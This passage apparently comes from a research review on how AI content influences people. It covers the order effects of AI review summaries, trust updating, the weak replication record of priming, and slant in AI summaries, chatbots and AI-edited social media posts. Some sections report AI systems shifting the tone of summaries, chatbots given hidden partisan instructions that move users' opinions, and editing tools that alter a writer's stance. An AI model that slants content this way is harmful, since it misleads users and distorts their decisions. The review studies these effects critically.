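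A summary at the top might also stop people from reading on. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center analysis in which Google users were less likely to click on links when a search page included an AI summary. Someone who reads only the summary has no later information to weigh against it. The top position would then be influential even without a primacy effect in the strict sense, which requires a person to take in both earlier and later information and give the earlier more weight.

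Researchers cannot use attitude scores to separate these explanations. They could use eye-tracking or a question about the summary's contents to identify who read it, then compare readers who saw it in different places. That comparison would lose some of the protection of random assignment, because people who read to the middle of a page may be more careful than those who don't. A better method is to show each piece of information on its own screen, in random order, so that nobody can miss one by stopping early.

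Summaries of benefits shifted attitudes more among participants who knew little about the topic and among those who trusted AI more. Position may also have had a larger effect on these groups, but the evidence for that was not statistically significant.

### AI summaries and customer reviews

To separate the sources, Wang and colleagues asked 278 US adults to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, participants first saw the seller's description from Amazon. They then saw an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, one after the other, in either order. After each of the three stages, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

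Wang and colleagues took the summaries from Amazon's "Customers say" panels and edited each by hand to make a positive and a negative version. For example, the camera's autofocus was fast in the positive version and slow in the negative one. Each positive set of reviews had two five-star and two four-star reviews, and each negative set had two one-star and two two-star reviews. Each participant saw all four combinations of positive and negative summaries and reviews, one per product, so the summary and the reviews disagreed for half the products. Participants were randomly assigned to read either the summary first or the reviews first for every product.

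On average, an AI summary moved the product rating 0.64 points in the summary's direction. The shift depended heavily on the summary's place in the order and its tone. The published regression coefficients give the following shifts for someone whose previous rating was average.

| Outcome and AI summary | Shift when read before the reviews, in points | Shift when read after the reviews, in points |
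|---|---|---|
| Product rating, negative summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Product rating, positive summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Likelihood of buying, negative summary | 1.35 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of buying, positive summary | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Negative summaries may have had more effect partly because people's initial ratings had more room to fall than to rise. A seller's description is flattering, so those ratings were probably above the middle of the scale. The contrast rule predicts the same imbalance, because negative evidence reduces a high belief more than positive evidence raises it.

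User reviews had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first source anchored people's judgement and that only user reviews could displace an existing anchor. They also say their results support their hypothesis that final judgements would align more with whichever source people saw first.

Their measure does not test that hypothesis, however, because it defines a source's influence as the change in the rating immediately after participants saw that source. A summary shown at the second stage can change ratings a lot, but the reviews shown at the third can change them back. A test of the hypothesis would compare the final ratings in the two orders for products on which the two sources disagreed. Final ratings closer to the AI summary when it came first would show primacy, and ratings closer to it when it came last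 would show recency.

The statistic behind the verdict is also not evidence of a general advantage for whatever comes first. It is the difference in influence, averaged over both sources, between people who read the summary first and people who read the reviews first. If coming first helped both sources equally, the summary's gain in one group would match the reviews' gain in the other, and the difference would be about zero. It was 0.25 of a point because the summary gained from coming first while the reviews lost nothing from coming second, so the result concerns AI summaries in particular.

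Participants gave a rating after every stage, so the step-by-step version of the belief-adjustment model applies, and it predicts recency when the sources conflict. In the worked example above, a negative review lowered the belief by 0.15 when it came first and by 0.195 when it followed a positive one. It would have lowered the belief by only 0.105 if it had followed another negative review of the same strength. The average of 0.195 and 0.105 is 0.15, so the contrast rule predicts that, averaged over conflicting and agreeing pairs, a source moves people as far when it comes second as when it comes first.

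User reviews fit this prediction. They had the same average influence whether people read them before or after the summary, and they influenced people more when they contradicted it. People left 22.5% of product ratings unchanged after reading reviews that conflicted with the summary, compared with 43.2% when the two agreed. People who read the reviews first did not yet know what the summary would say, so the difference must come almost entirely from those who read the reviews second.

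AI summaries do not fit this pattern. Their average influence on the product rating fell from 0.89 points when shown first to 0.39 when shown second, and contradicting the reviews added little to it. Participants seem to have given the summary less weight once they had read the reviews, and some said so. One wrote, "I listen to people over AI." The summary may also have added little for people who had just read reviews, whereas the reviews contain details that the summary leaves out. Both explanations depend on the kind of source rather than on primacy.

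Ignoring the summary may be a mistake. A real summary draws on far more than four reviews, so if it is accurate, it should be a better guide to the average customer's experience. In the experiment, though, half the summaries contradicted the only reviews participants could check, which gave them reason to be suspicious. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real summaries also tend to be more measured than the ones they wrote.

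Participants did not always recognise which source had influenced them more. For about 28% of products, they ranked the reviews as more helpful although the AI summary had shifted their rating further. The opposite error occurred for only about 5%. Wang and colleagues interpret this as unnoticed reliance on the AI summary. However, ranking a source as more helpful isn't quite the same as saying it had more influence, and because participants nearly always preferred the reviews, most of their errors were bound to be in that direction.

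The repeated ratings could also have affected the order effects. Shoppers don't normally rate a product after each thing they read, and asking them to do so encourages step-by-step updating. An ordinary shopper may judge only once, after reading everything, and in that case the model predicts primacy for short, simple material. The same summary could therefore influence someone who reads it first on Amazon more than it influenced participants in the experiment.

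### Trust after successes and errors

Order also affects what people believe about an AI system itself. If a chatbot answers five questions correctly and five wrongly, a recency effect would lead someone watching to trust it more when the errors come first, while a primacy effect would lead them to trust it more when the errors come last.

There is some evidence for both primacy and recency. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) describes earlier work by the same team in which good and bad first impressions affected how much people relied on a system and how they thought it worked. It also notes that researchers had paid little attention to the order in which users see a system's outputs. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) cites studies that tracked trust trial by trial and found that recent outcomes had extra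 weight. It also cites work by Schreiner and colleagues in which people judging a sequence of evidence often gave the most weight to the last outcome.

In their own experiment, 240 US adults each completed 30 trials. A simulated AI assistant helped them check grammar (it was right in 30% of trials), plan trips (60%) and answer questions about pictures (90%). In each trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then learned the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

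Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with a Bayesian benchmark that treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a number of imaginary earlier trials:

new belief = (S × starting belief + successes) ÷ (S + successes + errors)

S is the number of imaginary trials, so a belief with a large S is hard to shift. With a starting belief of 70% and an S of 10, one error should reduce the belief to 7 ÷ 11, or about 64%. The order of successes and errors doesn't affect the result, so five successes followed by five errors lead to the same belief as the reverse.

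Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark. In the example, their belief would have dropped about 3 points instead of 6. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Each extra 10 points of belief at the end of a task predicted about 3 more points at the start of the next, even though the tasks had little in common and the AI's accuracy changed sharply between them. Participants who expected the AI to be right were more likely to let it answer.

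*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found that 67.3% of reported beliefs did not change at all after feedback. Among those that did, the updates were about 95% of the benchmark's size. What looked like slow updating may therefore have been occasional jumps, mostly after outcomes that surprised people. But looking only at reports that changed selects for larger updates, and people may report the same number after a small change in belief. Someone whose trust falls from 70 to 68, for example, may enter 70 again.

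Slow updating is different from primacy and can occur alongside recency. If a user always moves 5% of the way from their current belief towards the latest outcome, they react weakly to every outcome but still give recent ones more weight than old ones. The latest outcome has a weight of 0.05, while the one nine trials earlier has a weight of 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 0.03.

The AI's errors fell at random points in each block, so the experiment wasn't designed to compare early errors with late ones. The bead-drawing task in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* came closer to this comparison. Some of its sequences put most of the evidence for the right answer near the start, and others put it near the end. An equivalent test of trust would give two groups the same ten answers from an AI, with the errors at the start for one group and at the end for the other, and then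 ask both how much they trust it. The mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues opened with ten correct suggestions, which may have built trust in the AI product that survived its later errors, but no group saw the errors first, so there is no way to tell.

### AI content just before a decision

There is little evidence on the effect of AI content that people see last, just before they decide. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the AI summary moved product ratings less than half as far, on average, among participants who read it after the reviews as among those who read it first.

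By contrast, in the simulated criminal cases of Agudo and colleagues, people's final decisions were not significantly more accurate when they saw the AI's wrong rating last instead of first. However, the AI in those cases gave its own verdict, while the shopping summary was presented only as a report of what customers had written, which participants could check against the reviews in front of them.

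People's existing beliefs also limit the effect of a late recommendation. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants estimated the probability of one of two answers, "Over 21" or "Under 21", before and after they saw an AI's recommendation. If they were already at least 90% sure of "Over 21" and the AI agreed, their estimates moved by less than one percentage point on average. The contrast rule predicts a similarly small change. With the sensitivity and strength from the worked example, a belief of 0.95 would rise by only 0.015. But participants stopped responding to agreement at a much lower level of belief than the rule implies. Above a belief of 0.62, a recommendation of "Over 21" had no detectable effect on average, whereas the rule predicts a rise of about 0.11 at 0.62. Recommendations that contradicted participants' beliefs had a larger effect than those that agreed. The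 study had no group that saw the recommendation first, so it doesn't compare late advice with early advice.

All of this concerns decisions made within one sitting, but outside the laboratory more time often passes between one source and the next. A shopper might read reviews on Monday and ask a chatbot on Saturday, just before paying. Miller and Campbell's result suggests that the chatbot's answer would have more influence, because by then the shopper would have forgotten much of what the reviews said. To test this, researchers could give people identical text labelled as AI-generated or human-written, present it before or after another source, vary the delay between the two and record a single purchase at the end.

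## Priming by AI-generated words and ideas

Priming can influence a shopper without giving any information about the product, unlike reviews and summaries, which work partly by informing. If a chatbot's holiday tips are full of words like "thrifty" and "bargain", the reader might then buy the cheaper of two kettles simply because saving money is on their mind.

Psychologists use "priming" for at least three effects, and the evidence for them ranges from excellent to poor. People recognise a word faster after a related one. They reuse wording and sentence structure they have just heard. They may also act differently after reading words unrelated to what they are doing, though this claim is the most disputed.

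### Faster recognition of related words

Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, showed 12 high school students pairs of letter strings and asked them to press "yes" if both were real words. Correct answers took 855 milliseconds on average for related words such as "bread" and "butter", and 940 for unrelated words such as "bread" and "doctor". In a second experiment, 12 other students judged whether the two strings were the same kind (both words or both non-words), and they responded 117 milliseconds faster to related words than to unrelated ones. One explanation is that memory stores related words close together, so finding one makes it quicker to reach the other.

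This kind of priming is robust, and it doesn't require people to notice the first word. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of experiments with subliminal words in which the average effect size was d = 0.80. But the priming affects how quickly people process a word, and a difference of a tenth of a second doesn't mean they will make a different decision.

Dai and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of priming and first impressions, which is closer to everyday judgement. Reading words such as "rude" and "stab" can make people see someone else as more hostile, and the average effect of this type was 0.35. In other experiments it covered, primes had the opposite effect. The meta-analysis did not check for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successful studies and leave out failures.

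### Reusing wording and sentence structure

In 1986 Kathryn Bock had people repeat a sentence and then describe an unrelated picture. They tended to reuse the sentence's structure, so someone who had just said "the boy gave a book to the girl" was more likely to describe the next picture with the pattern "gave something to someone" instead of "gave someone something". Mahowald and colleagues pooled 73 papers on this effect in 2016. They estimated that people who would otherwise use a structure half the time use it about 63% of the time after priming, and 77% if the two sentences also share a key word.

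Speakers also pick up each other's names for things. In a 2011 study by Branigan and colleagues, participants took turns naming pictures with a partner who sometimes used an unusual name. Participants copied the unusual names more often when they believed the partner was a computer, especially a basic one. Automatic priming should not depend on who is listening, so some of the copying was probably an effort to be understood. People have less need to make that effort with current chatbots, which handle synonyms well.

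Yakura and colleagues (2024) analysed transcripts of academic talks on YouTube and found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common after its release. The study was observational, and some speakers may have read from scripts that ChatGPT had edited, while others may have picked up the words from colleagues. A word that stays in someone's vocabulary for months also looks more like ordinary learning than priming.

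### Changes in behaviour

The best-known claim that priming changes behaviour comes from a 1996 paper by Bargh, Chen and Burrows. They gave 30 students sets of five scrambled words and asked them to make a four-word sentence from each set. For half the students, the sets included words associated with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo" and "wrinkle", but none about slowness. Afterwards, someone with a hidden stopwatch timed each student walking 9.75 metres down a corridor. Students who had read the old-age words took 8.28 seconds, compared with 7.30 for the others. When the experiment was repeated with 30 new students, the times were 8.20 and 7.23 seconds. If the groups were equal in size, these differences correspond to effect sizes (d) of about 1.0 and 0.8, which are very large for such a brief exposure to a few words.

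Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment with 120 students, timing them with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. The average walking time was 6.27 seconds for students who saw the old-age words and 6.39 seconds for those who didn't, which was not a significant difference.

They then tested whether the people running the experiment could have produced the original result. Ten new experimenters tested 50 students and knew which of them had read the old-age words. Half of the experimenters expected those students to walk more slowly, and the sensors showed that they did, taking 6.95 seconds compared with 6.52 for the other students. The other half expected them to walk faster. The sensors recorded almost no difference (6.07 and 6.01 seconds), but these experimenters' own stopwatches showed the difference they expected (5.80 and 6.43 seconds).

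Doyen and colleagues conclude that the words and the experimenters' expectations both contributed. But the experimenters could have treated the two groups of students differently, so expectations alone might explain the result. Bargh and colleagues had tried to keep their experimenter from knowing which words each student had, but Doyen and colleagues found that an experimenter could tell by glancing at the worksheet.

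Other social priming findings have also replicated poorly. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications. None of the 52 by independent teams produced a significant effect in the original direction, and their average effect size was d = 0.002. Of the 18 that involved an original author, 12 succeeded, with an average of d = 0.40. Original authors may know better how to run these experiments, but their expectations may also influence the results.

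The main evidence on the other side comes from Dai and colleagues, who combined 351 studies in which people saw an incidental word or image and researchers then measured their behavior, such as donating money or solving puzzles. The average effect was 0.37, but the estimate depends heavily on how one corrects for unpublished studies that found no effect.

| Estimate by Dai and colleagues | d |
|---|---|
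| All studies, uncorrected | 0.37 |
| Unpublished reports only | 0.26 |
| Corrected for larger effects in small studies (PEESE method) | 0.29 |
| Assuming that researchers shelve most results that are not significant in either direction | 0.27 |
| Assuming that researchers shelve most results that are not significantly positive | 0.03 |
| Preregistered studies only | 0.02 |

Dai and colleagues consider the effect real. They reject the assumption behind the 0.03 estimate because their data include many negative results, and they give little weight to the preregistered studies, which supplied only 13 of the 862 effects. Still, the 95% confidence interval for those 13 effects is −0.20 to 0.24, which is consistent with a small effect but excludes one of 0.37.

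Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a post on a blog about the reliability of psychological research, objects that the average mixes primes as different as money, religion and stereotypes, and does not identify any single procedure that works reliably. The variation between effects in the main model supports this objection, because it implies that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 1.2.

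Some incidental cues probably affect behaviour. Many may work in ordinary ways, because about 84% of the effects came from visible words or images that people could notice and go along with. (Priming is therefore not the same as the "subliminal techniques" that the law refers to.) But all 52 attempts by independent teams to repeat specific findings failed, so there is no good reason to expect that stray words in a chatbot's answer will change what someone buys or how they vote.

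### Fixation and similar ideas

Research on priming by AI has mostly tested ideas instead of single words. Designers use the term "fixation" when an example limits what people produce afterwards. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues asked 60 people with some experience of visual design to sketch as many avatars for a friendly chatbot as they could in 20 minutes. Everyone saw the same sample avatar, which the researchers had drawn with 14 distinctive features. A third worked unaided, a third could use Google Image Search, and a third could use Midjourney, an AI image generator.

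Two raters counted how many of the 14 features reappeared in each sketch. A typical sketch repeated about 24% of the features without help, 33% with image search and 35% with Midjourney (percentages converted from the published coefficients). The gap between the two tools is far smaller than the uncertainty around it, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of browsing for pictures than about any effect specific to AI.

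The fixation score also doesn't measure copying from AI, because the features came from the researchers' sample. Midjourney may have kept people close to that sample if they described it in their prompts. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues did notice in interviews and sketches that some participants moved on from the sample and became fixated on Midjourney's images instead.

Later summaries overstate the result. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reports that the AI-assisted designs had less variety than those made with image search or no aid, but in the original analysis, the estimate for variety was lowest with image search. Originality fell slightly with Midjourney. The average sketch made with Midjourney was of a type that 83% of the other participants had not drawn, compared with 86% for people who worked unaided.

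AI-generated ideas can make different people's writing more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories, alone or with one or more story ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas more creative, but those stories were more similar to one another. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing* (2026) cites a comparable result by Anderson and colleagues for ideas that people developed with ChatGPT.

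The AI's ideas could have primed the writers and narrowed their imaginations. Or the writers may simply have used the ideas, which may have been alike to begin with. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) placed 200 product ideas from people and 200 from GPT-4 on a map according to their meaning. Human ideas appeared in 20 of the map's 35 squares, and AI ideas in 16. Counting squares is a crude measure, but if the AI's ideas are even slightly clustered, writers who accept them will produce similar stories without any change in how they think.

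Later experiments suggest that the similarity of people's ideas depends on how they use the AI. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants thought of unusual uses for objects with a chatbot that either suggested ideas or asked questions. Participants' ideas became more diverse after they answered the questions. The suggestions narrowed the range of ideas in the first experiment but not in a follow-up meant to validate it. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) adds that much of the evidence for similarity comes from experiments that limited back-and-forth with the AI, and that people with more to gain from standing out might resist the AI's influence.

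### A test for priming

An effect should meet two conditions to count as priming. It should appear when the content gives people no new information or argument relevant to what they do next, and it should fade quickly, within minutes or after a few unrelated tasks. If an AI's story idea ends up in a writer's story, the effect fails the first condition because the writer has accepted a suggestion.

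Some psychologists would dispute the second condition. They hold that a word such as "strive" can activate a goal that persists or even strengthens until the person can act on it. Bargh and colleagues reported in 2001 that words about achievement improved performance on a demanding task, and that the improvement was larger after a five-minute delay. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (Harris, Coburn and colleagues, 2013) found no effect with 98 people, nor with another 66 after the same delay. Samples of that size can miss a small effect, but for now the evidence for long-lasting priming is weak. Such priming has also had little testing, since 82% of the studies in the meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues put no other task between the prime and the measured behaviour.

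*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn et al., 2023), a well-known experiment, meets neither condition despite the word "priming" in its title. In the study, 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot, which was either built on the language model GPT-3 or a simple rule-based one. The researchers first told some participants that the chatbot had caring motives, others that it was manipulative, and the rest that it had no motives. The description did not depend on which chatbot they used. People who expected a caring chatbot rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective, and the differences were larger for the GPT-3 chatbot.

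A statement about a counsellor's motives is information, and people who believe a counsellor is manipulative have a reason to distrust what it says. The effect did not fade during the session. With the GPT-3 chatbot, conversations became more positive over time among people who expected care and more negative among those who expected manipulation, probably because the chatbot responded to the tone of what they wrote.

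The experiment primed beliefs about the AI with text the researchers supplied before the chatbot produced any output, so it is not evidence of priming by AI output. It belongs with the labelling experiments of Logg and colleagues, in which identical advice had more influence when people thought it came from an algorithm. The finding matters in practice because companies choose how to describe their chatbots.

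### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment showing that incidental wording in AI-generated text changes a later, unrelated decision. Experiments in which autocomplete suggestions shift people's attitudes don't test this, because the suggestions express opinions on the same topic the attitudes are about.

A direct test would give each person one of two versions of a chatbot's answer, with the same facts but with words about thrift added to one version, and then offer everyone an unrelated purchase. Half would decide immediately and half after spending ten minutes on something else. Other groups would read the same two texts attributed to a human author, to test whether the source matters.

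The test would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.2, and about 1,570 for a d of 0.1. With 15 students per group, as in the corridor experiments, a true effect of 0.37 would reach significance only about one time in six.

To test whether AI-generated ideas prime people, researchers could show participants an AI-generated example and then give them a different problem that the example doesn't help solve. If their solutions still became more alike, it could not be because they had adopted the example's idea. A comparison group would need to see equally typical examples written by people, because any example can cause fixation.

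## Slant in AI summaries and answers

The content of a chatbot's answer can change what someone buys, even if nobody meant it to persuade, though stray words in the answer probably won't. When a language model summarises a long text, it drops some points and compresses and rewords the rest. Each step can shift the emphasis while every sentence stays true. The reader sees only the summary, and would have to read the original to find out what is missing.

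In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) describe a customer's review of a tablet. The customer called it fun, useful for the price, light, attractive and sometimes very fast, but complained about the storage, connection, speakers and battery, and decided to return it. The summary by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, kept two points of praise (customization and apps) and four complaints. It left out that the customer still enjoyed the tablet most of the time. Alessa and colleagues classify the review as neutral and the summary as negative. But because the customer decided to return the tablet, the summary arguably conveys the verdict better than the label "neutral" does.

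### How often summaries change the tone

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, the published version of the same work, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) report that summaries changed the tone of the source in 26.42% of cases. They had language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. They counted the tone as changed if the two labels differed.

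They also measured whether summaries relied too much on the start of the source. They split each source into thirds and scored how close in meaning the summary was to each third, with 1 as a perfect match. A summary counted as favouring early text if it scored more than 0.05 higher against the first third than against the middle third. On average, 10.12% of summaries did.

| Model | Tone changed: reviews | Tone changed: interviews | Early text favoured: reviews | Early text favoured: interviews |
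|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

All six models are small or old by current standards. The two newest, Qwen3 and Gemma-3, favoured early text most and changed the tone of interviews most, so newer models are not necessarily more faithful.

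GPT-4o-mini's mistakes could account for part of the tone changes. Alessa and colleagues checked it on 500 Amazon reviews, and its ratings matched the customers' stars 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of reviews and 8% of summaries independently, the two labels could differ in up to 1 − 0.92² ≈ 15% of cases without any real change in tone. Three of the six models had about that rate of tone change on reviews. The true figure for labelling errors is probably lower, because some of the 8% will be reviews whose wording doesn't match their stars, and GPT-4o-mini would tend to give such a review the same label before and after summarising.

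The changes also went in different directions. In Alessa and colleagues' breakdown for the first four models, the most common change in summaries of reviews was from positive to neutral, which affected 6–7% of summaries for three of the models and 21% for Phi-3-mini. Among summaries of interviews, 7–9% went from neutral to negative and 9–13% from negative to neutral.

A model that favours early text when it summarises shows a primacy effect, which adds to any effect of where the summary appears on the page. Its summary of a review that opens with praise and ends with criticism would be too favourable. But many writers put their main point first, so even a good summary will sometimes resemble the opening more than the middle. The measure also ignores the final third of the source.

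To measure hallucination, meaning made-up or wrong answers, the researchers asked models whether political news items from after their training data ended were true, and also showed them a negated version of each item. They report that models hallucinated on 60.33% of these questions, which matches the average rate at which three models rejected true items (25%, 65% and 91%). Phi-3-mini, the model with the 91% rate, also rejected 98% of the false items, so it was calling nearly everything false. The 60.33% figure describes wrong guesses about events the models had never encountered, not the share of statements in an AI summary that are invented.

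### The reading experiment

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment on whether changes in tone affect readers. The researchers showed 70 people either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52% after reading an original review. Summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

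The university says customers were "32% more likely" to buy, but the increase from 52% to 84% is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms.

The researchers measured the 32-point gap on examples chosen for their extreme changes, in which a neutral or negative review had become a positive summary, so it is not the average effect of an AI summary. For the four models with a breakdown, only about 4% of review summaries changed in that way. If those summaries had the full 32-point effect and the rest had none, AI summaries would raise purchases by about 1.3 percentage points overall. The more common change, from positive to neutral, would presumably lower purchases.

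The participants may also have reasoned sensibly from wrong information, because a summary that turns a complaint into a recommendation misreports the customer's verdict. A third group reading AI summaries that kept the original tone would have shown how much of the gap came from the slant and how much from reading shorter, tidier text.

Wang and Wang, in *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?*, tracked 3,781 Amazon products between February 2023 and February 2024 and concluded that AI review summaries increased purchases. They compared the change in sales of products that gained a summary with the change for products that did not (a difference-in-differences model). But a summary could increase sales by saving shoppers time, so the result isn't evidence that Amazon's summaries are too positive.

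### Accurate summaries of history

A summary can change opinions even when all its facts are right. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,912 participants short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and of student protests in 1968 that demanded more representation for ethnic minorities in universities. The sample resembled the US population demographically.

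One group read Wikipedia's entries, and another read summaries that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request. Two more groups read summaries that GPT-4o was asked to write with a liberal or a conservative slant. The slanted versions differed in framing, tone and emphasis but remained accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

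*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports an average answer of 3.47 after people read Wikipedia and 3.57 after they read the default GPT-4o summaries. If the standard deviation was about 1 point, which would be normal for this kind of scale, Cohen's d was about 0.1, less than half the effect on attitudes that Xu and colleagues found for search summaries stressing benefits.

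The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives towards liberal opinions, while the conservative summaries mainly moved conservatives. Dolan suggests that people accept what fits their beliefs and resist what doesn't. That would explain why liberals resisted the conservative summaries, but not why conservatives responded to the liberal ones. The conservative summaries may have been less convincing.

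The researchers chose obscure events because people with firm opinions are harder to persuade. Karell, the senior author, told Dolan that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect. The result therefore applies best to subjects that readers know little about, which are also the subjects they have most reason to ask a chatbot about.

### Conversations with a biased chatbot

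In a conversation, a chatbot can apply its slant to the user's own questions and plans. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of a chatbot. They created the biased versions by adding a hidden instruction to each message, such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat." The instruction gave the chatbot a political identity but didn't tell it to change the user's mind, unlike the instructions in experiments on deliberate persuasion.

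*Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) describes the two tasks. In the first, participants gave their opinions on little-known topics, such as the Lacey Act of 1900 (a US wildlife law), discussed the topics with the chatbot and gave their opinions again. In the second, they acted as a city's mayor and divided a budget among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare, before and after asking the chatbot for feedback.

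Participants' opinions and budgets both moved towards the chatbot's politics, even when their own politics were the opposite. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education funding and gave more to veterans and public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal version did roughly the reverse. The effect was smaller for Republicans on topics that conservatives usually support, probably because their support was already high.

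In the budget conversations, the researchers found that the biased versions used persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, no more often than the neutral one. But their framing differed, with the conservative version discussing the budget in terms of security, defence and health, and the liberal version in terms of fairness, equality and the economy. This fits the idea that the difference in emphasis influenced people, though the researchers did not vary framing on its own. A chatbot that takes a party's side will also recommend different amounts of money, and people may have followed those recommendations.

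About half of the people who used a biased version recognised afterwards that it was biased, and it influenced them as much as it influenced those who didn't. This is weak evidence that recognising bias doesn't help people resist it. If the three groups were equal in size, the comparison was between about 100 people who noticed and 100 who didn't, which is enough to detect a difference of d = 0.4 reliably but not one of 0.2. Some participants may also have recognised the bias only when the researchers asked about it, after it had already influenced them.

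### Posts that AI has edited

A model can also add a slant when it edits a person's own words. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft social media posts from human-written arguments, or to improve existing human-written posts, on 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. LinkedIn offered a similar feature for more than two years. In an example the researchers made up, a post that calls AI a possibly useful tool for education comes back as a call to "embrace the potential of AI".

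Software scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing its meaning with posts people had already labelled. The bias of an edit is the edited text's score minus the original's. When Google's Gemma-3-12B improved Twitter posts, the average bias was in favour on every topic except atheism. The models shared many tendencies. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* lists shifts towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and away from atheism and the death penalty.

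A model's stated opinions do not reliably predict how it will edit. The correlation between stated opinions and edits was 0.41, and models that expressed a favourable view of atheism made posts about it less favourable.

The scores could also partly reflect style. If posts against feminism tend to be angrier than posts in favour, a model that removes the anger would make the software rate any post as more favourable, even if the writer's position hadn't changed. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that adding a conservative viewpoint to the instructions weakened or reversed the shift in favour of abortion, so the scores respond to political content, but style could still affect them too. The study had no human readers to judge whether the positions had changed.

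### Simulated spread through a network

These shifts in edited posts are measurements. Tsirtsis and colleagues' claims about public opinion come from a simulation. They adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each person repeatedly updates their opinion:

new opinion = stubbornness × starting opinion + (1 − stubbornness) × average opinion in the posts they read

In a simplified version, everyone uses the AI, and it moves each posted opinion a fixed fraction of the way towards a point of its own. If everyone is equally stubborn and people influence one another equally, the long-run shift in average opinion is the shift from one round of editing multiplied by

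(1 − stubbornness) ÷ (stubbornness + (1 − stubbornness) × fraction)

Suppose average opinion starts at 0.40 and the AI moves posts 20% of the way towards 0.70. One round of editing shifts the average by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. With a stubbornness of 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 1.6, so average opinion eventually rises by about 0.095. The eventual rise is larger than the shift from one edit because people adopt some of the slant they read and write their next posts from that position, and the AI then edits those posts too. If stubbornness is above about 0.44, the multiplier is below 1 and the network reduces the bias.

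Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran the model on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using the shifts they had measured for Gemma-3-12B. When 60% of users had the AI edit everything they posted, average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, the highest ratio in any setting they tried. A ratio like this can be large partly because the one-off bias is small.

The simulation's network connections and AI edits come from data, but its users' starting opinions, stubbornness and use of AI are assumptions. Real users might reject an edit that overstates their view, and they also hear opinions outside the platform. The simulation shows that amplification is possible under these assumptions, but nobody has observed it on a real network.

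### Slant from a platform's instructions

The same study traced one slant to its source. The social network X has an "Explain this post" feature that uses the chatbot Grok to give background on a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature from X's published instructions and ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Another language model classified the resulting 1,170 claims.

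For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post and 4% opposed it. The estimated gap in support was 24 percentage points (95% credible interval 9 to 38).

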